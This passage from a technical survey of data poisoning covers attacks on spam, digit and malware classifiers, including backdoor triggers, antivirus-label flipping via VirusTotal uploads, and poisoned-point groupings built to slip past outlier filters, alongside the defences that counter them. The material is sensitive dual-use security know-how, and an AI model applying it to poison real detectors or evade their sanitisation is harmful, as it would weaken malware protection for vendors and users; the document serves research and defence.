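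Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam and ransomware, with 100 training examples and up to 20 injected points. When the attacker controlled 15% of the spam training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

The attacker can also aim for particular mistakes by relabelling the validation examples with the desired wrong answers and minimising the loss on them. In a test with all ten digits and 1,000 training images, the attacker wanted a logistic regression model to classify 8s as 3s. With a poisoning rate below 4%, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the error on 3s increased slightly.

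Muñoz-González and colleagues found a larger network harder to damage. They injected ten images into a training set of 1,000 for a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, and its error did not rise significantly. Ten points optimised against a logistic regression model raised its error from 2% to 4.3%. Ten images is a very small attack, so the test does not show that deep networks are safe. Five years later, Cinà and colleagues still thought it unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practical settings.

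Researchers are still looking for ways to compute the outer gradient more efficiently. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses poisoning as one of its test problems, with a generator network that turns random noise into poisoned examples. Other researchers avoid the nested problem because it takes a lot of computation to solve, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Beta poisoning replaces it with a simple heuristic.

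### Poison made for a substitute model

An attacker who does not know the victim's learning algorithm can compute the poison against a substitute. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried this with the two linear classifiers and the small network on spam and ransomware. Points computed against one linear classifier did almost as much damage to the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the network. Points computed against the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

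Poisoned points did not transfer between logistic regression and the convolutional network. Those made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those made for the network did no more harm to logistic regression than random label flips. The changes made to images to poison the network were too small to see and far too small to affect a linear model.

In all these tests, the attacker knew everything needed except the victim's algorithm, including the training data. A real attacker would often have to use substitute data too.

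### Whether a better attack exists

Gradient methods find a local maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) looked for a guaranteed upper limit on the damage. In their version of logistic regression, the inner problem always has exactly one solution, so it can be replaced exactly by the condition that its gradient is zero. They then rewrite this condition so that its only difficult parts are products of two unknowns. A general-purpose solver can handle these by searching smaller and smaller regions and computing an upper limit on the damage in each. With an hour for each attack, the new formulation gave much tighter limits than the direct one, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

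Finding a good attack is much easier. With a local solver and five random starting points, the search took less than a second on seven of eight data sets and at most about a minute on the eighth, the spam data set Spambase. Injecting five points for every 100 clean ones reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on breast cancer diagnosis, 13.2 on forged banknotes and 26.0 on Spambase.

The Spambase results also show a weakness in the attacker's objective. When Costa and colleagues quadrupled the number of injected points, the loss on clean data rose by about 10%, but accuracy hardly fell further. The attacker maximises a smooth loss because it has a useful gradient, but that loss can keep rising when the model becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong.

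### Data that resist injected points

Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on undefended linear models, again with three injected points for every 100 clean ones. On any one data set, the attacks mostly did similar damage, but the damage varied greatly between data sets, which suggests that the data matter as much as the attack. The table shows the best attack on a linear support vector machine.

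| Data set | Clean error | Added error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
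| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along w, the direction in which the clean model separates the classes. Separation is the distance between the class averages, and spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Size is the range that injected points can cover, which is limited, for example, when pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. The data sets that resist poisoning have well-separated, compact classes and allow injected points only a small range.

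A model's error before poisoning is a poor guide to how easily it can be poisoned. The model for the census data is wrong a fifth of the time, yet poisoning barely makes it worse. Suya and colleagues filtered the Enron set by removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. This almost eliminated the error before poisoning but did not make the model any harder to poison.

A short argument explains why size matters. The poisoned model minimises the loss on clean and injected data together, so its total loss cannot exceed that of the clean model on the same data. The clean model's hinge loss on a permitted point is at most 1 + Size, and a model's error rate never exceeds its average hinge loss. With ε injected points for each clean one, this gives

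error after poisoning ≤ clean hinge loss + ε(1 + Size).

If the clean hinge loss is 0.05, ε is 3% and the size is 4, no attack can push the error above 20%. If the size is 100 instead, the limit is above 100%, so it does not restrict the error.

Suya and colleagues worked out the exact best attack for data with a single feature, in a simplified model where each class follows a bell curve and the weight can only be +1 or −1. The attacker needs to inject only two kinds of point, one at each end of the permitted range, both with the wrong label. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and shifting the boundary by one standard deviation raises it to 8.0%. If they are eight apart, the same shift raises the error to only 0.07%. If the permitted range is wide enough, the attacker can reverse the sign of the weight, which makes the model misclassify almost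 everything.

For real data, the evidence is mainly a correlation, and an undiscovered attack might work better on the data sets that look robust. One experiment suggests that a defender can improve these properties. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from image networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and poisoning did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between the added error and each ratio. The test assumes that nobody has poisoned the network that supplies the features.

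## How malware detectors are poisoned

Companies that train malware detectors get many of their files, and most of the labels, from services that accept programs from anyone. An attacker can therefore add a file to the training data without breaking into any system. The file's label is harder to control because antivirus software assigns it, and attacks on malware detectors differ mainly in how they deal with this.

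### From submission to training set

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless software is especially hard to cover, since it includes custom programs and many versions of every popular one. Security companies therefore rely on files that users submit to sharing platforms, sometimes adding a smaller collection they have checked themselves.

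Suppose a small firm uploads its new photo editor to VirusTotal, the best-known of these platforms, to check that antivirus products accept it. The file can then reach a training set in five steps.

1. More than 70 commercial antivirus engines scan the file, and the platform stores it with their verdicts.
2. A security company or research group with paid access downloads the file and the verdicts.
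3. The group reduces the verdicts to one label, usually by calling the file malicious if enough engines flag it.
4. A program extracts features from the file, such as the permissions it requests, the functions it calls or the frequencies of its bytes.
5. A learning algorithm fits the detector to the features and labels.

An outsider controls only what they upload and how often. They cannot set the threshold in step 3 or see the training in step 5, but the content of their file determines both the verdicts in step 1 and the features in step 4. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, which are fingerprints or short byte patterns taken from known malware, while a learned detector usually summarises much larger parts of the file. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, point out that changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely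 changing the features. The file then enters the training set with the wrong label, although nobody has tampered with the label.

Public research datasets have the same weakness. EMBER, a widely used collection of features from 1.1 million Windows programs, takes its labels from VirusTotal and counts a program as malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it. Yang and colleagues describe about ten engines as a common threshold elsewhere. Microsoft's Malware Classification Challenge takes its labels from a single vendor.

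### Random flips across types of detector

The simplest experiments skip this chain and flip labels directly. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) trained eight types of model on 216,352 Windows files with 54 features each. It flipped the labels of a random 10% and then 20% of the training files in each class, and left the test files unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the test files.

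| Detector | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Perceptron | 75.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 73.0% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
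| Decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |

At 10%, the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, lost the most, at 35 points, followed by the support vector machine, at 25. At 20%, the perceptron lost 26 points and the decision tree lost 19.

Several of these figures reflect the training more than the poisoning. About 65% of the files were malware, so a program that flagged everything would have beaten the decision tree even with clean labels. The tree had fitted its training data almost perfectly but learned little that applied to new files. The multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, improved when labels were flipped, and two models did better at 20% than at 10%. Aryal and colleagues attribute the recovery at 20% to the flips being unguided, but they trained each model only once per setting, so chance could also explain it. The support vector machine's loss at 10% is also inconsistent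 with Khan and Abusaqer's result on handwritten digits, where a linear machine lost about five points with twice as many random wrong labels. A more believable estimate is the loss of about 15 points at 20% for both nearest neighbours and logistic regression, the two models that worked best on clean data.

In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) tested ten models and found nearly the opposite ranking. Their multilayer perceptron and support vector machine kept almost all their accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, was also robust, but two faster versions of it were not. The random forest, which had lost little at 10% in the earlier comparison, was the least robust model, and its accuracy fell steadily from the first flips.

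The tasks were different, however, because Bhargava and Stamp's models sorted 8,054 malicious files into seven families and never had to recognise a harmless program. With two classes, the correct label is no longer the most common once random flips pass 50%. With seven families, it stays the most common until about 86% of a family's labels are wrong, provided the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six. If 60% are wrong, for example, each wrong label gets 10% and the correct one keeps 40%. Three of the families also made up 97% of the files, so overall accuracy barely reflects performance on the other four.

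The two comparisons therefore don't establish a general ranking of model types. They also don't cover attackers who choose which labels to flip. One attack on Android malware detectors makes this choice using silhouette values, which measure how well a file fits its cluster.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Severi and colleagues looked for an attack that works even when antivirus engines label every file correctly. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds an unusual combination of feature values, the trigger, to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to malware, which the detector then classifies as harmless.

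They chose the features with SHAP, which divides a model's score for a file into a contribution from each feature. Features with large contributions give the attacker the most influence. The attacker can then choose a combination of values that is common in the training data or one that is rare. Suppose a combination already occurs in 2,000 training files, half of them malware. If the attacker adds 6,000 harmless files with it, 87.5% of the files that carry it are harmless. If the combination occurred nowhere before, the figure is 100%. The model therefore learns a stronger link between a rare combination and harmless files, but 6,000 files that share values found nowhere else are also easier to notice.

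Severi and colleagues tested the attack on the EMBER data with 600,000 training files. When 1% of these files carried a trigger of eight features out of 2,351, a detector based on boosted decision trees recognised on average less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger, all of which it had recognised before. With 0.25% poison, it still missed more than half. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network was harder to attack and required a larger trigger. With 32 features and 1% poison, it recognised about 5% of the malware carrying the trigger.

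These results assume an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In a real program, many features depend on one another or cannot be changed without breaking the program. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could set reliably in Windows files. An attacker limited to these, who could query the detector but not look inside it, reduced recognition of marked malware to about 45% at a 1% poisoning rate. A still weaker attacker, with a substitute model and a fifth of the training data, reduced recognition by only about 11 percentage points.

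Some of the measured success may not come from poisoning. In *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) found that an unpoisoned detector recognised only 3.57% of marked malware. The trigger then works as ordinary evasion, and an attacker would gain little by submitting poisoned files first. To separate the two effects, researchers have to test the same marked malware on a clean detector.

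### Strong triggers and inconspicuous ones

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues tested how the choice of trigger values affects both the success of the attack and the chance of detection. They counted an attack as successful only if the clean detector caught the marked malware and the poisoned one let it through. They kept the trigger features fixed, poisoned 1% of the training set and repeated each test three times.

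The researchers measured detectability with Isolation Forest, an outlier filter that repeatedly splits the data at random. An example that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high abnormality score. In the table, "success" is the share of marked malware that gets past the detector when all the poison stays in the training set, and "caught" is the share of the poison that the filter finds. The attacker marked harmless files that resemble malware.

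| Trigger values | Success, 2018 data | Caught, 2018 data | Success, 2024 data | Caught, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest in the data | 97.9% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| At the 95th percentile | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Low influence, often found together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Typical of harmless files, often found together | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Copied from a representative harmless file | 42.7% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

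The strongest trigger would fail against this filter. But an attacker who accepts a success rate about four points lower on the 2018 data can hide almost all the poison. Two other outlier filters showed a similar pattern, though both caught less of the conspicuous poison and one caught more of the inconspicuous poison.

The choice of harmless files to carry the trigger matters as much as the trigger's values. When the attacker marked random harmless files in the 2024 data, no trigger succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. Harmless files that resemble malware lie close to the boundary between the classes, so their benign labels affect that boundary more.

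Utomo and colleagues changed only the extracted features, so some of these triggers might be hard to build into actual programs. They also tested just one type of detector. Ho and colleagues had more success against the original attack with a filter that uses several models and exploits poisoned files' sensitivity to noise in their features. The filter raised recognition of marked malware from 3.42% to 93.2%.

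### Getting antivirus engines to mislabel harmless apps

An attacker can also exploit antivirus engines' mistakes. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) describe AndroVenom, an attack that makes these engines flag harmless Android apps. The attacker adds a small piece of known malware that never runs, in a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore. The engines recognise the fragment and call the app malicious, which effectively flips its label without the attacker having access to it, while the app's features remain those of a harmless app.

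Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, marked them as research samples and later had them deleted. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each app. As a control, the group uploaded more than 20,000 apps it had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. These verdicts came from a real service, but the group then simulated the poisoning on about 33,000 training apps.

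The indiscriminate attack did modest damage at low poisoning rates. Because the detectors' strictness could be adjusted, Lan and colleagues compared them at a fixed false alarm rate, the share of harmless apps flagged. At 1%, a linear support vector machine caught 92.4% of malware when trained on clean data, 91.4% when 1% of the training set was poisoned and 57.3% when 20% was. Boosted trees fell only from 96.5% to 91.3% at the highest poisoning rate. The paper's warning about poisoning just 1% of the data is based mainly on a neural network held to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, but varied by more than 13 points between runs.

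The targeted version needs far less poisoned data. Lan and colleagues targeted the TikTok app by adding five slightly different copies of it, labelled as malware, to the training data. These copies made up about 0.015% of the training set. At a false alarm rate of 1%, four of the five detectors then flagged the real TikTok app in all ten runs, and the neural network did so in eight. Detection of other malware barely changed. A stricter threshold, which limited false alarms to 0.1%, protected some of the detectors. The support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even after a thousand poisoned copies, but the two random forests still did in at least eight runs out of ten.

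Lan and colleagues also tried a filter that compares each training app's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The filter is meant to find isolated labelling errors, but the poisoned copies are one another's neighbours and share the same wrong label. With 100 copies and a 1% false alarm rate, it hardly reduced the attack's success. It also removed so much useful data that, even without an attack, one random forest's detection rate at the stricter threshold fell from 66.8% to 18.5% or lower.

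### Bi-Iocane: wrong labels in both directions

AndroVenom depends on a blind spot in the feature extractor and can only make harmless software look malicious. Yang and colleagues removed both limits with Bi-Iocane, published in September 2026. It changes the few bytes that determine an antivirus engine's verdict, so that the engine labels malware as harmless or harmless software as malicious. The attacker needs to query the engines but does not need to know anything about the detector trained on their verdicts.

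The attack works because the altered file and the original look almost the same to a learned detector. If the training set contains many altered copies of a program, all mislabelled, the detector learns to mislabel the original too. The attacker can then release the original malware, or wait for the detector to block a competitor's product.

Yang and colleagues ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines and trained eight detectors on the resulting labels. The detectors used six kinds of features, from byte statistics to images made from program code. Against one engine at a time, changes to the files switched the verdict from malicious to harmless for 91% of malware on average. On ten of the engines, changes switched the verdict from harmless to malicious for 86% of harmless files. The group found no change that did this on the other three.

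For the poisoning test, they chose 60 target programs, half of them malware, and added up to 100 altered copies of each to the training set. They used labels from Microsoft Defender alone and then from all 13 engines together, counting a file as malicious if any engine flagged it. The table shows how many of the original targets the eight detectors misclassified on average.

| Copies per target | Poisoning rate per target | Total for 60 targets | Misclassified, Defender labels | Misclassified, 13-engine labels |
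|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The main result, an average misclassification rate of 92.08% with 13 engines, is usually quoted with the poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. But the training set in that test contained the poison for all 60 targets, so the attacker controlled 3.711% of it. An attacker targeting only one program would need just 0.06%. Yang and colleagues tested this case with two programs, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software, and all eight detectors misclassified both at that rate. This supports the lower figure, but two programs are a small sample.

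Ordinary tests barely revealed the attack. The average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, never fell more than 0.15 points below the 97.43% measured without poisoning.

Six defences did little to stop the attack. Five were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of training files in each class, and the sixth trained five models on separate parts of the data and combined their votes. With the most effective defence, which filters files by their training loss, the detectors still misclassified 82.14% of the targets with 13-engine labels. The filters removed more files than the attacker had added, so they could have removed all the poisoned files by ranking them as most suspicious. The poisoned files ranked lower because they resemble ordinary programs and one another.

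The attack is more realistic for making harmless software look malicious than for disguising malware. When Yang and colleagues sent 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual threshold and enough to damage the software's reputation. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so most builders of data sets would still label them as malicious. The attack's ability to disguise malware therefore depends on the smaller set of 13 engines.

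Both directions also assume that the builder keeps up to 100 near-copies of the same program. Yang and colleagues recommend looking for groups of very similar files and limiting their number or weight. They also suggest recording where each file came from and running or inspecting files whose verdicts are close to the threshold or have suddenly changed. Their tests included none of these measures.

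### Evasive malware that ends up in the training set

Training data can be mislabelled even if nobody intends to poison it. Malware authors alter their files to evade detection, and a file that succeeds may enter a training set labelled as harmless. Košťál and Jureček simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026). They used automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs, added some of them to the training data of a new detector, and varied how many were mislabelled.

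When altered files with the wrong label made up 0.5% of the training set, the share of other altered malware that escaped the detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 0.996. Adding correctly labelled altered files generally made altered malware easier to catch. On this data set, the benefit persisted when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but at 20% the escape rate rose above its original level.

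The jump to 92.8% comes from a data set with only 17 malware families and many similar files. A detector trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the group's more varied second data set, so it had learned to recognise a fairly narrow range of malware. With the second data set, 72.9% of altered malware escaped before any poisoning, which left less room for poisoning to raise that rate.

This test measured whether altered files escape detection, whereas the Bi-Iocane test measured whether the original malware does. It shows how a whole style of evasion can become more effective once a detector has learned from files that used it successfully. However, altered files do not always do much harm. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) replaced 10% of a small training set with files from one alteration tool at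 a time. The detection rate at 1% false alarms went from 62.4% to between 59.6% and 63.8%, depending on the tool. When they combined files from several tools in a larger set, the detection rate differed slightly between the two kinds of file, at 83.9% for altered harmless programs and 86.1% for altered malware.

### Episodes outside the laboratory

Much less has been published about poisoning in practice. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives more detail on the VirusTotal case that NIST lists, in which someone uploaded many near-identical files of one ransomware family. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of that family. Many of the files did not run, but antivirus vendors still classified them as that ransomware. The catalogue does not identify who uploaded the files or quantify the damage to any detector. The case makes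 one assumption behind Bi-Iocane more plausible, because many near-copies passed through the labelling process, although McAfee's researchers eventually noticed them.

An older case remains an allegation. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, whom it did not name, had accused the company of secretly trying to make rival antivirus products flag harmless files. They said staff added malicious code to common, legitimate files and submitted these anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that competitors would block the clean originals. The alleged aim was the same as AndroVenom's, but the alleged targets were rival antivirus products, not necessarily models that learn from data. Kaspersky denied ever having run such a campaign and said it had been a victim of similar attacks. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause false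 alarms in their products, but they did not blame Kaspersky.

The same report describes a related experiment that Kaspersky had carried out openly. To show that competitors were copying its work, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. If engines copy one another in this way, a single mistake may lead many of them to flag the same file, so a higher threshold in step 3 offers less protection than it would if the engines judged files independently.

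## Removing outlying training examples, and attacks that survive removal

The outlier filters in the Bi-Iocane tests removed more files than the attacker had added, yet the attack still worked. Such filters rely on the plausible assumption that an injected point must look unusual to do much damage, because one that resembles the honest examples should barely change the model. Removing the most unusual examples should then remove most of the damage. This works well against attackers who ignore the filter but badly against those who plan for it.

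### How filters score an example

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The table gives the score each filter assigns to an example with features x and label y, where m is the centre of the example's own class (the average of all examples with that label) and m′ is the centre of the other class.

| Filter | Score | An example scores high if |
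|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | ‖x − m‖ | it lies far from its class centre in any direction |
| Distance along the centre line | size of (m − m′)·(x − m) | it lies far from its class centre along the line that joins the two centres |
| Neighbour distance | distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour | few other examples lie near it |
| Training loss | max(0, 1 − y f(x)) | a model f trained on all the data fits it badly |
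| Residual | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | it varies in directions in which the other examples hardly vary |

Distance to the centre treats all features alike. With thousands of features, ordinary variation in the irrelevant ones can hide a large shift in the few that separate the classes. The centre-line filter therefore measures distance only along the direction from one class to the other. The loss filter is similar, but its direction is learned in training. The neighbour filter makes no assumption about the shape of a class. V contains the main directions of variation in the data, and VVᵀx is the part of x that lies along them. The residual is the rest of x, which should be small for honest examples if they vary mainly in a few directions.

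Reject On Negative Impact, the test that Nelson and colleagues tried on spam, instead measures how much each candidate training example worsens the classifier's performance on trusted examples. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues consider the test impractical for many applications because it requires retraining the classifier for every candidate. They also say it can overfit when there are few examples relative to the number of features.

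The defender also has to choose a threshold. Koh and colleagues remove the top 5% of each class, which needs no trusted data but discards 5% of the honest examples even when nobody attacks. Paudice and colleagues measure distances to trusted examples and set the threshold at a percentile of those examples' scores. At the 99th percentile, the filter should remove about 1% of the honest examples and every poisoned one above the threshold, so the defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate. Trusted data also keep the attacker from influencing the scores. Without them, the centres, the neighbours, the model f and the directions V are all computed from data that may be poisoned.

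### A far point and a tight group

An example with one feature shows how much the choice of filter matters. Nine honest examples of one class lie at the integers from −4 to 4. The attacker injects four points with the same label, one at −27 and a group at 8.9, 9 and 9.1. The injected points sum to zero, so the class centre stays at 0. The neighbour filter uses the second-nearest neighbour.

| Examples | Distance to the centre | Neighbour distance |
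|---|---|---|
| Far point at −27 | 27 | 24 |
| Group around 9 | 8.9 to 9.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Honest, at −4 and 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Honest, from −3 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |

With a threshold of 5, the centre filter removes all four injected points and nothing else. With a threshold of 1.5, the neighbour filter removes the far point and the two honest examples at the edges, but keeps the group, whose members have the lowest scores. A filter that used the third-nearest neighbour would remove the group, since it has only three points, but the attacker could respond by adding a fourth.

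### Attackers who ignore the filter

Paudice and colleagues tested their trusted-data filters against poisoning points computed by following the gradient of a linear classifier's error. The attack only had to keep each feature within its valid range, so it pushed the points far from the honest data. The table shows the classifier's test error with a filter that measures the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted examples. The number of poisoning points is 20% of the size of the clean training set.

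| Data and attack | Clean error | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, optimised points | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits 1 and 7, optimised points | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spambase, flipped labels | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The filter almost cancelled the optimised attack on spam and greatly reduced it on digits. However, the defender had as many trusted examples as clean training examples (200 for spam and 800 for digits). Training on the trusted digits alone should give an error of about 3.7%, lower than filtering achieved. Koh and colleagues make the general point that a defender with plenty of trusted data can train on it directly. Whether a small trusted set is enough remains an open question, because the filter may reject honest examples that differ from the few trusted ones.

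No single filter was best on every dataset. One filter compares the density of an example's neighbourhood with the density of the neighbourhoods around it. It did best on spam and worst on digits, and Paudice and colleagues attribute the digits result to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features.

On spam, flipped labels did slightly less damage than optimised points without a filter, but more with one. A flipped example has the features of a real one, so a filter can detect it only by its distance from the centre of its new class. Suppose examples typically lie 10 units from their class centre and the two centres are 3 units apart. With many features, most of an example's variation is at right angles to the line between the centres, so a flipped example lies about √(10² + 3²) = 10.4 units from the centre of its new class. Many clean examples lie as far away. The difference is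 larger if the classes are well separated, and the filter did reduce the harm from carefully chosen flips on the digits.

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) filters out poisoned training examples without needing trusted data. It first clusters the examples by their features, ignoring their labels. It then adds the label, multiplied by a weight ω, as an extra coordinate and scores each example by its average squared distance to the others in its cluster. If 95% of a cluster has one label and 5% the other, the extra coordinate adds 0.95ω² to the score of a minority example and 0.05ω² to that of a majority one. Curie removes the examples whose scores are unusually high for the data set.

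Laishram and Phoha tested Curie against a gradient attack on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1. With 125 injected points, the accuracy of a linear support vector machine fell from 99.2% to 85.1%, and Curie restored it to 99.0%. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Changing the weight between 100 and 5,000 had little effect, but at 10,000, accuracy with 50 injected points fell to 91.7%. With three digits and 125 injected points, Curie raised accuracy from 91.8% to 96.1%.

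Curie works only if honest labels outnumber poisoned ones in each cluster. A tight group of injected points far from everything else would form its own cluster, where all the labels agree. Laishram and Phoha did not expect such a cluster, because they found that the poisoned points were not the outliers in feature space. Paudice and colleagues found the poisoned points far from the honest ones. Both studies used attacks that start from a mislabelled example and move it, so their findings may differ because the attacks moved the points different distances.

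### Attacks that obey the filter's limits

Laishram and Phoha noted that to get past Curie, an attacker would have to poison the model and evade the filter with the same points, and they knew of no attack that did both. Koh and colleagues built three such attacks. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which of the five filters the defender will use, so an attack counts as successful only if it raises the error whichever filter is used.

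The centre and centre-line filters each permit a fixed region around a class, and a few injected points hardly move it. The attacker can therefore treat the region as a constraint and search for the most damaging points inside it. The other three filters depend more on the injected points themselves, and the attacker passes them by placing the points close together:

- Under the neighbour filter, each injected point has the others as near neighbours. With 3% added poison, the Enron spam data contain about 124 injected points, while the filter checks only the fifth-nearest neighbour.
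- Under the residual filter, a direction that many injected points share can become one of the main directions of variation. V then includes it, and the residual shrinks.
- Under the loss filter, fitting one member of the group means fitting them all. This lowers the total loss much more than fitting an isolated point would, so training is more likely to do it.

An attacker can place the injected points together without weakening the attack. In a linear support vector machine, an injected point that violates the margin adds C·y·x to w, so 50 such points with the same label contribute exactly as much as 50 copies of their average. The average also violates the margin, because f is linear, and it lies in the permitted region if that region is convex, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Koh and colleagues prove that, if the permitted region stays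 fixed, an attacker can replace any set of injected points with copies of two points, one for each label. If the defender deletes duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

Their influence attack moves these two points along the gradient of the test loss and, after each step, returns them to the nearest permitted position. The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, first trains a bad model, the decoy, on the clean data plus some mislabelled test examples. It then looks for two permitted points whose gradient cancels that of the clean data at the decoy, so that training stops there. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, if its loss under the decoy is low. The poisoned points therefore move the model towards the decoy, where their loss is too low for the loss filter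 to remove them.

Word counts in text data have to be whole numbers, so the attacks solve for fractional counts and then round at random. A count of 0.3, for example, becomes 1 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. Rounding preserves the average count but increases the distance from the centre, because the expected square of the count rises from 0.09 to 0.3. The attacks therefore limit the expected distance after rounding, and they repeat each rounded point two or three times to keep the poisoned points close together.

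The table shows the errors of a linear support vector machine trained with three injected points for every 100 clean ones. Each error is the lowest across the five filters, which is the defender's best case. Without the injected points, the error was 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB, a set of film reviews.

| Attack | Error on Enron | Time to reach 17% on Enron | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
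| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The influence attack raised test error from about 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. An older kind of gradient attack, which does not group its points, could not raise the Enron error above 10% even when it kept the points inside the permitted region. Removing the neighbour and residual filters from the comparison would have made no difference, but the centre filter was essential because it limits how far away the injected points can lie. The influence attack was much less effective on images, where it raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7.

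The attacks also worked when the attacker was wrong about some of the defender's choices. They remained effective when the defender used a logistic loss or passed over the data only once, although in those cases the loss filter prevented much of the damage. With the centre filter, stronger regularisation, which favours a wide margin over fitting individual examples, generally increased the error even though it limits the influence of each point. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily regularised model is less able to fit the clean and poisoned examples together, so it fits the clean ones less well.

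The experiments cover only linear models and an attacker with unusually complete knowledge. The poisoned emails are also lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person reading them might notice what an automatic filter misses.

### Beta poisoning and defences that look for groups

A tight group can also give the attacker away. Beta poisoning, which *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) introduced, combines several real examples of one class into an injected point,

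x_p = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ.

The attacker adjusts the coefficients β until the poisoning point x_p lies where examples of one class are most common, then gives it the other class's label. When enough of these points lie in the middle of a class, no flat boundary can separate the two labels.

The injected points all end up near the same class centre and near one another. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* uses this in four defences:

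- The proximity defence reverses the usual neighbour filter and removes examples that are unusually close to their neighbours.
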